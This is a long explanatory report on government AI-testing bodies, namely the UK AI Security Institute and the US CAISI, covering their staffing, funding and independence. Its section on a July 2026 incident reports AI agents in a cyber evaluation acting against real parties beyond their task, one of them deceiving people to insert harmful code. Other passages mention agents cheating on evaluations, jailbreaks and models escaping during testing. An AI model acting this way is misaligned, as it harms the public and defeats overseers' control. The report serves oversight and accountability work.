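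AISI could continue its work. On 28 September it published a finding that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. Researchers can also test a model after its release, like anyone else, but by then attackers can use it too, and the developer has less reason to delay anything. Early access gives the developer time to fix the problems AISI finds before release.

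Parliament could give AISI a legal right to test models before companies sell them in Britain. This would help with a reluctant company, but it would not have solved the problem in September. British law would have required an American developer to share the model while the US government was asking it not to, and it's fairly clear that most American companies would listen to the US government. Earlier in 2026, the US government had gone further and blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national.

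Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to depend less on early access. They suggest it help build a British industry of firms that check AI systems, for example by helping to set the requirements for government contracts. They also want it to act as an honest broker in international research, because it belongs to neither of the AI superpowers. These two roles don't fit together very well, because other governments would notice that an institute helping British firms win business has a stake in their success.

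### What the researchers don't see and the public doesn't read

According to the New York Times, AISI's researchers do not receive information about how the leading models are trained, but AISI says its work with companies gives it "privileged access to their development approaches". Both statements could be true if companies explain some of their methods, particularly their safeguards, and keep the rest secret. In September 2025 AISI said that Anthropic and OpenAI had given it non-public tools and details of their safeguards, which is far less than a full account of training.

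The missing information limits what researchers can learn from a test. If a model solves a hard puzzle, researchers who can't see its training data may not know whether it worked out the answer or had seen it before. If it refuses a dangerous request, they may not know whether the developer trained it to refuse that sort of request in general or only in wording that resembles the test. AISI's testers write new puzzles and try new wording, but this takes time that looking at the training records might save.

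AISI also keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain companies and parts of government. Some of it has to stay private, such as a working method for getting weapons instructions out of a chatbot. But outsiders cannot tell whether AISI is holding back a result because it is dangerous, because it would embarrass a company, or because nobody has had time to write it up.

AISI gives researchers opportunities to publish, which helps their careers. Its staff have presented work at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and in December 2025 the journal Science published their study of how chatbots persuade people, which had over 76,000 participants. A researcher who studies persuasion or measurement can build a normal academic record there, though two years of work on biological weapons may leave much less to show the next employer.

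### Advice without powers

AISI cannot fine a company, delay a launch or order a fix. If it finds a dangerous flaw, the company decides what to do about it. Ministers don't have to act on its findings either, but AISI is much closer to them than most of the advisers in Brussels or at the OECD are. For a time its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the Prime Minister's adviser on AI.

In late November 2026 AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham about the growing risks of AI. Burnham quoted the letter to a parliamentary committee on 30 November, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The directors were "highly uncertain" but believed that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". They also wrote that current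 safety techniques had significant limitations and that no reliable evidence showed these techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

Burnham had AISI publish the letter the same day. He announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and said he would seek an international agreement on AI safety when Britain leads the G20 in 2027. He also told AISI to publish proposed international standards. Few government scientists see their advice lead to so much in a day. The letter can't have been the only cause, because an attack on the work and pensions ministry had taken services offline the week before, and the Prime Minister thought AI had probably assisted it. This kind of influence lasts only as long as the Prime Minister is interested. The EU's scientific panel has far less access to a head of government, but the AI Office must make a decision when the panel sends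 it an alert.

### Partners and test subjects

AISI does research with several of the companies whose models it tests. In December 2025 it expanded its partnership with Google DeepMind, which includes shared data and joint publications on subjects such as monitoring a model's written reasoning. It announced a partnership with Microsoft in May 2026, and the British government has broader agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere that commit those companies to working with AISI.

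AISI's researchers write papers with the companies whose models they test, and they rely on those companies to grant access voluntarily. In most other fields, such as food safety, people would wonder whether they could trust reports from an inspector with these ties. Like the evaluators on the EU's scientific panel, AISI's researchers have a reason to stay on good terms with the companies, because they could lose joint papers as well as access.

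AISI argues that cooperating with AI companies gets flaws fixed. Its work with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological risks revealed dozens of vulnerabilities, including new universal jailbreaks, methods that get round a model's safeguards on a wide range of requests. Xander Davies, who leads the red team, told the New York Times how companies respond when his team reports a problem: "They try to fix it, report something back to us." His team had recently broken through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours.

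This is a good argument for sharing technical details with companies, and there is some evidence that the partnerships haven't silenced AISI, which has published unflattering results about models from both OpenAI and Anthropic. But the argument applies only to flaws that companies agree are worth fixing. It doesn't address flaws that would delay a company by months, where independence matters most. AISI could easily reassure people by stating, for each partnership, whether the company can see findings before publication and how long it can delay them.

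AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who helped to found the institute, had a more direct conflict of interest because he was an early backer of Anthropic. He sold his shares in the company after joining AISI. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023, and by May 2026 it was likely to be worth $900 billion soon, although its shares will have risen by a smaller multiple because the company has issued new ones. "I've got a mortgage, so it wasn't a trivial decision at all," said Hogarth, who called the choice expensive but right.

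Selling the shares is a much better remedy than declaring an interest, since a chair who still owned them could have made a fortune from a company whose models his staff were testing. But selling is easier for a successful investor than for a young engineer whose savings are mostly in a former employer's shares. A government that required every recruit to sell would lose some of them, but it should probably still require it of anyone who tests a former employer's models.

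### The July 2026 incident

On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. AI agents in a cyber evaluation had been acting against real people and organisations on the live internet without being asked to. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) says that staff stopped the tests within about an hour of the alert.

The evaluation consisted of 122 runs with seven models. In ten of the runs, AISI found 19 actions that went beyond the task. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent deceived people while trying to get harmful code into publicly used software. A human reviewer rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of real harm, but it admitted that in several cases only someone's vigilance had prevented it.

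Agents misbehaved in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 and one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures don't show the models' normal rates of misbehaviour. One agent took most of the actions in a sustained effort, and later agents used things it had left behind, so the runs were not independent. AISI had also switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse and given the agents open internet access, to measure the most they could do. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task seem impossible to solve by permitted means, but agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions.

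AISI had considered open internet access an acceptable risk with weaker models, and wrote that "we did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". There had been warnings, including a report by its own researchers only a week earlier that they had found cheating in all of their cyber capability evaluations. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, some commentators wondered whether incidents like this were a stunt to show off the developers' new tools. It is hard to see what AISI would have gained from that, since the report is mostly embarrassing to AISI.

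AISI made three changes. Researchers must now justify giving agents internet access, and AISI is building finer controls over what they can reach. It is also introducing monitoring that can block an action during a test, whereas the general security monitoring it relied on before raised the alarm only afterwards. And it now designs evaluations on the assumption that a capable model may try to go beyond its task, and adds checks that the task can be solved by the intended route. Tighter controls will make some tests less realistic, because real attackers have internet access, but a laboratory that exists to protect the public shouldn't put the public at risk with its tests.

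AISI informed the affected parties, including GitHub, the software platform the agents had used, and worked with Anthropic and OpenAI on the investigation. It planned an independent review by METR, the evaluation organisation, while Anthropic planned its own assessment of its model's records. An outside review seems essential because AISI, which normally checks other people's safety claims, had nobody regularly checking its own.

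### Why researchers join, and where they go

Davies, a 25-year-old Harvard-educated American, chose AISI over a technology job in San Francisco. He explained his choice by saying that when his team finds a weakness, companies "actually strengthen their system with us". Geoffrey Irving, who had led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before becoming AISI's chief scientist, found it "extremely motivating to do technical work in this interdisciplinary context", alongside policy experts and civil servants. Yarin Gal, a professor who became research director, wrote of being "at the centre of the action where true impact can be made".

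Irving's and Gal's remarks come from AISI's recruitment page, which was unlikely to quote anyone who found the work boring. The salaries are better evidence, because people who could earn several times as much elsewhere must want something else from the job. Some of them told the New York Times that they saw it as a "tour of duty" in government.

The recruitment page now lists both Irving and Gal as former staff. Leung gave up her full-time posts at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons. She is now AISI's vice-chair and has a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Others have taken their experience to the EU, including Friederike Grosse-Holz at the AI Office and two of the vice-chairs who drafted the code of practice.

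These few prominent people may not be typical. Moves from AISI to companies whose models it tests matter most for regulatory capture, and these people's careers can't show how common such moves are. AISI could show this by publishing anonymous annual figures on how many of its technical staff left and what kind of employer they joined.

### Grants for people who stay outside

Researchers who don't want to move to London can apply for AISI funding instead. The largest programme is the Alignment Project, which funds research on getting AI systems to behave as people intend. According to AISI, the programme announced its first 60 projects in February 2026, and new funding partners brought its total funding to £27 million. If all of that went to the first 60 projects, the average would be £450,000, enough to pay a small team for a year or two, but some of it may be for later rounds.

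An earlier programme, on making society more resilient to AI, offered up to £200,000 per project to researchers in universities, companies and civil society. It made 20 awards in April 2025. AISI has also offered bounties for new evaluations, which suit people who have a good idea but no institution to support them. Beaumont wrote that the institute's programmes for outside researchers had attracted thousands of proposals, so competition is strong.

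Grant holders keep their jobs and avoid the vetting and the pay scale. They also give up most of what makes AISI unusual, because they don't work near the people who brief the Prime Minister. But outsiders can still contribute tests, because AISI gives away Inspect, the software it uses to run many of its evaluations. Several other national institutes also use Inspect, so a doctoral student who writes a good test for it can have that test running in a government laboratory without applying for a job there.

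## The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation: technical staff under changing political direction

The American counterpart to AISI is a small unit of the Commerce Department that tests advanced AI models and writes guidance on how to test them. Like AISI, it relies on companies to share unreleased models voluntarily and can't order them to fix anything, but it has far less money. It has had three names since 2023. In 2026 it lost two leaders in about three months, and White House officials reportedly told it to stop publishing its reports on AI models.

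### Three names in three years

The Commerce Department created the unit as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, on President Joe Biden's instructions (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement methods and technical standards in fields from fire safety to cybersecurity. NIST doesn't regulate AI companies, so a developer can show it a flawed model without risking a fine from it.

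Elizabeth Kelly, who had advised Biden on economic policy, became the center's first director in February 2024. Two months later the Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, named Paul Christiano head of AI safety. Christiano had led OpenAI's work on alignment and then founded the Alignment Research Center, the non-profit from which METR grew. The directors have changed since then, but Christiano still held his post in summer 2026, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, which adds that many people consider the unit's technical staff some of the strongest in Washington.

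In June 2025 Raimondo's successor, Howard Lutnick, re-established the institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The staff went on testing frontier models, although his statement had sounded like the end of safety testing. In July the administration also told them, in its AI Action Plan, to study whether Chinese models' answers were censored or repeated the Chinese Communist Party's talking points.

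In May 2026 the centre signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, as Axios reported in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). It already worked with OpenAI and Anthropic. Later that month, according to Transformer, the Commerce Department removed without explanation the section of its website that described the new agreements.

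By 12 October 2026 CAISI had its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The change followed an executive order, described in Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026), that required the whole executive branch to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for a future system far more capable than people, but American government documents now use it for any AI, so the new name doesn't mean that the centre has changed its subject.

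### One evaluation: DeepSeek V4 Pro

On 1 May 2026 the centre published NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), a test of the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated so far. V4 Pro is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its trained parameters, so the researchers could run it on rented chips without asking DeepSeek.

The center's staff used the settings DeepSeek recommends and first repeated one of the company's own tests, a set of hard science questions called GPQA-Diamond. They got the same result, so a low score elsewhere was unlikely to come from a setup mistake. Then they ran nine benchmarks in five fields, all chosen before they saw any results. For tests of models acting as agents, they used Inspect, the British institute's free software, and gave every model the same token budget.

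| Test | Field | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench | Software | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| FrontierScience | Science | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 97% | 92% | 100% |
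| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 96% | 94% | 99% |

To turn such a table into one number, the researchers borrowed a method from school testing called item response theory. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

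If a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, the probability that it solves the task is one half. The centre finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the record of which models solved which tasks, then puts the abilities on a scale like chess ratings, where a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260.

If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1. Opus 4.6 is 199 points ahead, which multiplies the odds by 10^(199/400), or about 3.1, and gives it a 76% chance of solving it. GPT-5.5 is 460 points ahead, so its odds are about 14 to 1 and its chance is 93%.

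In the last step, the researchers converted points into months behind the frontier. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released roughly eight months earlier, so they concluded that it was eight months behind. DeepSeek's own figures made the model look about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only two months old.

The choice of tests explains the difference. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests and on FrontierScience, but fell well behind on hacking, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. DeepSeek could hardly have trained on PortBench, which the centre built and keeps private, or on the unpublished ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in the test. A model that does much better on public tests than on private ones may have been trained on the public ones.

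The eight-month lag also depends on how the fields were weighted. The researchers gave each field equal weight, so the one hacking test counted as much as the three mathematics tests together, and they had estimated V4 Pro's hacking score from only some of the tasks. Giving mathematics more weight would shorten the lag. Equal weighting is reasonable, and the centre disclosed it, so readers can disagree with it. In July the centre assessed another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, and found that its overall level was similar to that of an American model released six months before it, but its hacking ability was similar to that of one released only four months before it (NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026)). A single lag can hide such differences, and the four-month figure is more useful to officials worried about cyberattacks.

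The researchers also compared V4 Pro's costs with those of GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model similar enough in price and performance. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

Besides testing AI systems, the staff have written guidance on the statistics of evaluations and on monitoring systems after release. According to NIST, they have also agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the federal government, evaluate AI before agencies adopt it.

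### Two directors in three months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead the centre, but he was out almost immediately. Few people with that much recent experience of frontier models have run a government office.

Reports differ on what happened to Burns. Transformer reports that the White House removed him four days into the job, partly because of its antipathy towards Anthropic. According to MeriTalk, the Washington Post reported that he had to resign after the White House realised where he used to work. Mitchell, writing in the conservative Daily Signal and citing people familiar with the matter and a Commerce Department official, reported that Burns was still being onboarded when the department "decided to move in a different direction" and chose Chris Fall. The Daily Signal first reported that Burns would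 leave the centre, then corrected the story.

The accounts of his status are largely compatible, since someone can be four days into a new job and still be completing paperwork. They differ more on who made the decision and why. The Commerce Department gave no reason for its reversal. At the time, Anthropic was in open conflict with the Pentagon, which had declared the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to allow unrestricted use of its models. The Post's explanation therefore seems more likely.

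A government has legitimate reason to worry when a former Anthropic employee oversees tests of Anthropic's models. The usual remedies are to have the person sell any shares and stay out of cases involving the former employer. Removing someone because the administration is angry with that employer is different, and it affects people besides Burns, because a researcher at any leading company who is considering joining the centre must now guess whether the President will still be on good terms with that company in a year.

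Fall had managed government research before, as head of the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term, but he left after three months. The Commerce Department confirmed his resignation on 20 July, and an official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary. Arvind Raman took over as acting director of the center. He is a former dean of engineering at Purdue University and had become director of NIST three weeks earlier.

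The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks. It had not done so by 8 November, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. Raman was therefore running the centre as well as the rest of NIST.

### The halt in publication

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI that asked companies to voluntarily give the government access to frontier models up to 30 days before wider release. It also told the Treasury Secretary, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency to develop a classified way of measuring how good models are at hacking. The NSA's director decides when to share the results with developers and researchers, as Senator Budd's office (2026) explains in a letter to the White House.

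A week later, on 9 June, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had directed the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while they carried out the order. The officials included Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises the Journal's story. The directive came amid concern that criminals or terrorists could use models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Testing inside the government was to continue. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing.

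The centre still publishes some of its research, although AP wrote in November that it "has stopped publishing its research". It released its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 17 July, nine days after finishing it. The same month, it and the British institute published a joint test of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI (NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026)). An assessment of GLM-5.3, which came out in mid-August, followed. More recently, the centre has issued guidance on how companies should prepare for incidents while training and testing AI. On 24 November it published draft guidance on measuring uplift, the extra ability a person gains from using an AI system, and asked for comments by 22 February 2027 (NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026)).

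All three model assessments after June concern Chinese models, so the pause either ended quickly or applied mainly to American models. The second seems more likely. A report that a Chinese model is months behind and poorly protected suits the administration, while a report that an American model is dangerous would embarrass the company and perhaps the officials who allowed its release. It's hard to be sure, because the centre rarely published separate reports on American models before June either.

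Members of both parties objected. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, on 26 June. He supported giving the NSA a role but asked them to let the centre publish "to the extent possible", because published findings help other researchers and warn businesses about unsafe Chinese models. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wrote to Lutnick on 13 August. He asked the department to justify, by 1 September, the departures of Burns and Fall, the removal of the testing agreements from its website and the block on reports (Khanna, 2026).

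Khanna also asked why the centre no longer published findings on Chinese propaganda and censorship, which the AI Action Plan had requested. The centre's first evaluation of DeepSeek's models, in September 2025, had covered censorship (NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*). The evaluation of V4 Pro covered only abilities and costs. That evaluation appeared on 1 May, more than a month before the reported order, so the order can't be the original reason for the gap. The staff may have dropped the subject to save time or because someone told them to.

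AISI quickly published its scores for Mythos, which shows that results can be made public even if some test methods should stay secret. By contrast, the White House decided in August to keep even its framework for evaluating advanced models private and to share the details only with participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Outside researchers therefore can't check whether the tests are any good.

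A researcher who takes a job at the center can probably still publish papers on test methods and Chinese models. Work on unreleased American models, the main attraction of the job for many people, may never appear under the researcher's name.

### Closer to the White House

On 12 October The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, to report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays the story, doesn't name them. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department and said the centre's leaders had to be closer to where the White House makes decisions about AI. A Commerce official said that six months earlier Lutnick had himself invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre.

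Two former officials told AP, in a report published on 8 November, that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre formally remains part of the Commerce Department. An informal reporting line is in some ways harder to deal with than a formal transfer, because a researcher who gets conflicting instructions from NIST and the White House has no written rule for choosing between them.

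Critics fear that officials will alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry or the President. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a science-policy non-profit, told AP that the hope was for such institutions to have nonpartisan or bipartisan experts who serve the public. Others expect the centre to gain prominence, and perhaps money, from being closer to Trump.

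The optimists have a point, because the centre had very little influence under the old arrangement. In 2026 the government restricted exports of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and it delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The centre was only peripherally involved, according to Transformer. Its staff seem to have tested Anthropic's model days before it went offline, and Fall had a briefing on what it could do. But the outcome depended on a struggle between people the President listened to, including the Treasury Secretary, the White House chief of staff and several business leaders. Three people who understood the test results might have been consulted if they had worked at the White House.

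But the critics can point to the pause in publication, which Cairncross reportedly helped to order. He is one of the two people to whom the officials would report. No evidence has emerged that anyone changed a finding, and the White House would not need to change one if it could decline to publish it. AISI shows that scientists can work close to a head of government and still speak publicly, since its directors' warning to the Prime Minister appeared on the day he quoted it. The American centre would need a similar habit or, better, a written rule requiring it to publish a summary of every evaluation within a fixed time unless a named official gives a security reason for withholding it. Without one, the centre looks likely to lose more than it gains by moving closer to the White House, because its influence would depend on a few officials' goodwill and the public would lose its only way of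 checking the work.

In October, Trump made Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, his AI czar and announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate policy, but neither step settles who must consider the centre's advice.

### Ten million dollars a year

Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the centre for fiscal 2026. The centre also has a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, which brings this year's total to about $15 million, according to Transformer. AISI's £66 million (roughly $89 million) is almost nine times the centre's regular budget. Transformer's figure is "almost six times" because it counts the loan, which AP's figure of one-eighth leaves out.

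If a researcher costs $250,000 a year with benefits and overheads, $10 million pays for 40 people and leaves nothing for computing. Transformer reports that AISI has more than three times as many staff as the centre. If that comparison counts everyone at AISI, not just researchers, the centre has fewer than about 80 people.

The American centre's smaller budget may have led it to find fewer vulnerabilities. OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several that AISI found and none from the centre. The centre may have reported its findings privately, especially if they involve classified work, so this is only weak evidence that it found less. But its team is a fraction of AISI's size and has to cover Chinese models, American models and guidance for industry, so it will probably miss things.

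OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. Companies may back the centre because they value competent testers. They may also prefer a voluntary partner inside a standards agency to a regulator that can fine them, so their support is a reason to examine which powers would come with the money.

### What Congress could change for the staff

One Commerce Secretary created the centre and another renamed it, so a future secretary could close it. The *AI Security and Innovation Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) would instead establish the centre in law and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, introduced the bill on 18 June with four co-sponsors, and the House science committee approved it unanimously a week later.

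The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). An authorisation only sets how much Congress may spend, and a separate appropriation must provide the money. Obernolte called the amount insufficient and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the proposal because nobody yet knew the right figure. House rules also limited how much the committee could add.

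A less noticed part of the bill, which matters more for recruitment, caps the number of "critical technical experts" the centre can hire. Obernolte proposed an amendment to remove the cap but withdrew it too. In the Great American AI Act, a larger draft he wrote with the Democrat Lori Trahan, the same phrase covers specialists whom the centre could pay above normal government limits, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Higher pay for a few people would help fill the most senior posts, but a testing laboratory also needs many good engineers, and a cap would leave most of them on ordinary salaries. AISI avoids this problem by paying an allowance to its technical staff generally. Another Senate bill, S. 3952, also includes a section on expanding the authority to hire critical technical experts.

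The House bill would keep evaluations voluntary and confidential. According to PolicyRisk's summary, *AI Security and Innovation Act*, the bill would also protect what companies share from public disclosure and from use in regulation. This should make companies more willing to share their files. However, a researcher who found a serious problem in those files could tell the company and colleagues in government but might have no way to get a regulator to act.

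The bill also orders a study of whether to move the centre out of NIST. Some lawmakers have considered moving it to the Energy, State or Defense departments, because the Commerce Department's task of promoting growth can conflict with safety. The Energy Department has supercomputers and long experience in national security research. For staff who want to publish, NIST is probably the better employer, even after the events of June. The Great American AI Act would keep the centre in the Commerce Department but outside NIST, authorise $300 million over three years and have it license the private organisations that audit AI companies. Its staff would then spend part of their time assessing these auditors, which is closer to regulation than to research.

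A newer proposal, the draft SAFE AI Act, would change the staff's daily work most. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that the bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and place government evaluators inside AI companies. Companies now decide which models to show the centre and when. An evaluator inside a company could watch a model during training and see how the company uses it internally, long before release. That might have helped with the OpenAI models that escaped in July 2026, because they did their damage during testing.

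The obvious danger is regulatory capture, since the evaluators would work beside a company's engineers every day. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long faced the same problem with the inspectors it stations at power plants, and it limits how long each can stay at one site. AI evaluators would need a similar limit, and a temporary ban on joining the company afterwards would help. They would also need someone outside the company to report their findings to. The draft seems to provide for this, since the new regulator could block dangerous models.

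Staffing such a scheme would be difficult. Placing four evaluators at each of six companies would take 24 people, a large share of a centre this size, and all of them would need the skills the companies pay most for. The centre's own researchers would be the natural first recruits, which could leave few people to do its current work.

None of these proposals was law by early December 2026. If the House bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its provisions would take effect 18 months after it passed. Even if the next Congress passed it immediately, the first evaluators would probably not start work inside a company before the second half of 2028.

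## Fellowships and temporary assignments in the US government

US agencies borrow researchers from universities and non-profits, and congressional offices host fellows paid by scientific societies or philanthropists. Some of the technical advice in Washington therefore comes from people who will leave within a year or two and may not be paid by the government.

### The Intergovernmental Personnel Act

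The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 (IPA) lets federal agencies take staff on secondment from state, local and tribal governments, universities and "other eligible organizations", according to the General Services Administration (GSA). The last group consists mainly of non-profits that do research or advise governments. For-profit companies don't qualify. Since 1997, according to the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), each agency has decided for itself which other organisations are eligible, so a non-profit has to convince only the agency that wants its researcher. The non-profit must also have employed the researcher in a career post for at least 90 days.

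The researcher stays on the home employer's payroll, and the two organisations negotiate who covers the cost. According to GSA, the host agency may pay all, some or none of it. If a university pays a professor $200,000 and the agency agrees to cover 60%, the university keeps paying the full salary and the agency reimburses it $120,000. This suits universities much better than the EU's secondment rules, which require the home employer to cover the salary.

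An assignment can last two years, and the agency can extend it by two more if both organisations benefit. After four continuous years, the researcher must return to the home employer for at least 12 months before another assignment, according to AcqNotes, a reference site on defence purchasing. Assignments can also be part-time or occasional, so a professor can keep teaching.

### Special government employees

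Researchers who work for companies can instead become special government employees. This status is for people whom the government expects to employ for at most 130 days in any 365-day period, or about two and a half days a week. They may be paid or unpaid, and they can usually keep their outside jobs. The venture capitalist David Sacks held this status as President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency.

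A separate law forbids ordinary federal employees to take outside pay for their government work, but it exempts special government employees. An AI company could therefore keep paying a researcher who advises an agency two days a week. Companies cannot lend staff to agencies under the IPA, whereas the conflict-of-interest rules are almost the only safeguard when a company's researcher becomes a special government employee.

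### Three fellowships

The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has placed scientists in Congress since 1973 and later began placing them in federal agencies too. TechCongress, a non-profit, has placed technologists in Congress since 2016. The Horizon Institute for Public Service is newer and focuses on AI, biotechnology and other emerging technologies.

| | AAAS | TechCongress | Horizon |
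|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects | AAAS or a partner scientific society, then the host office | TechCongress, then the host office | Horizon, then the fellow and host choose each other |
| Who pays | Usually the host agency, or a scientific society for posts in Congress | TechCongress, mainly from philanthropic grants | Horizon, from philanthropic grants |
| Where fellows work | Congress and agencies | Congress | Congress, agencies and think tanks |
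| Usual length | One year, often renewable in agencies | About a year | One to two years |

The programmes also have financial ties. *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a profile on the grant-tracking site Impala, lists $240,000 from Horizon to TechCongress's foundation and $150,000 to AAAS.

Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder, described its programme in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Fellows get about ten weeks of part-time training, mostly online, in how Washington works and how to write for policymakers. Then they talk to possible hosts, and if both sides agree, Horizon funds the placement. In 2023 most fellows earned $105,000 a year plus a health-insurance stipend, and recent graduates in junior posts earned $70,000. Horizon kept salaries moderate because it wanted people who would later accept government pay.

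The host directs the fellow's work. In a senator's office, a fellow's week might include reading a draft bill, preparing questions for a hearing, meeting lobbyists and writing a one-page memo on whether a company's claim about its model is plausible. Work in an agency can be closer to project management and may not involve AI. One of Horizon's first fellows helped run the health department's programme of free Covid tests and masks.

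### The US Tech Force

The government started a larger programme of its own, the US Tech Force, on 15 December 2025. It recruits software engineers, data scientists and other technologists for two years, at salaries of $150,000 to $200,000, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump is recruiting tech personnel for government Tech Force* (2025). The administration had shed more than 300,000 federal jobs that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Partners With AI Firms to Build Tech Talent Pipeline* (2025). The Tech Force's stated purpose is to modernise the government's technology, so most members will probably never advise on AI policy.

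OPM wanted about 1,000 people in the first cohort. By May 2026 agencies had hired roughly 200, of whom only ten had started work. About 60 had started by June and about 500 by mid-November, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). OPM's director, Scott Kupor, said the programme was "going really well". Nearly 90 people a month started between June and November, and at that rate the programme would reach 1,000 around May 2027, about 17 months after its launch.

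Officials blamed familiar federal procedures. The Energy Department's chief information officer said onboarding took too long even after the Tech Force had found a candidate. Pete Waterman, who directs a federal programme for approving cloud services, wrote in a post that the legal preference for veterans had made hiring difficult, and the government temporarily put him on leave over it. Money may be another obstacle. *US Tech Force*, an analysis by the Institute for Law & AI, recommends that Congress give agencies specific funding for these hires and that OPM match people to agencies instead of letting agencies compete for the best candidates.

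According to OPM, partner companies provide training, nominate their own employees for temporary service and help members find industry jobs afterwards. MeriTalk's *OPM Launches US Tech Force to Recruit Early Career Talent* reported Kupor's promise that after two years Mark Zuckerberg and other technology executives would be "clamoring" for members. This is a good way to attract 25-year-olds but does little to build a permanent technical staff. It also means a member who helps an agency choose a supplier may hope to work for one of the bidders. *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs* (Newhouse, 2026) describes a House bill that would make it easier for members to stay in government.

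### The rule on personal finances

Section 208 of the federal criminal code applies to executive branch employees, including special government employees and people on IPA assignments. They may not participate personally and substantially in a "particular matter" if they know it would directly and predictably affect their own finances. The same rule covers the finances of their spouse, their minor children, and any organisation that employs them or is negotiating a job with them. A professor on loan from Stanford therefore can't help decide on a grant to Stanford. Violations can lead to up to a year in prison, or up to five years if wilful.

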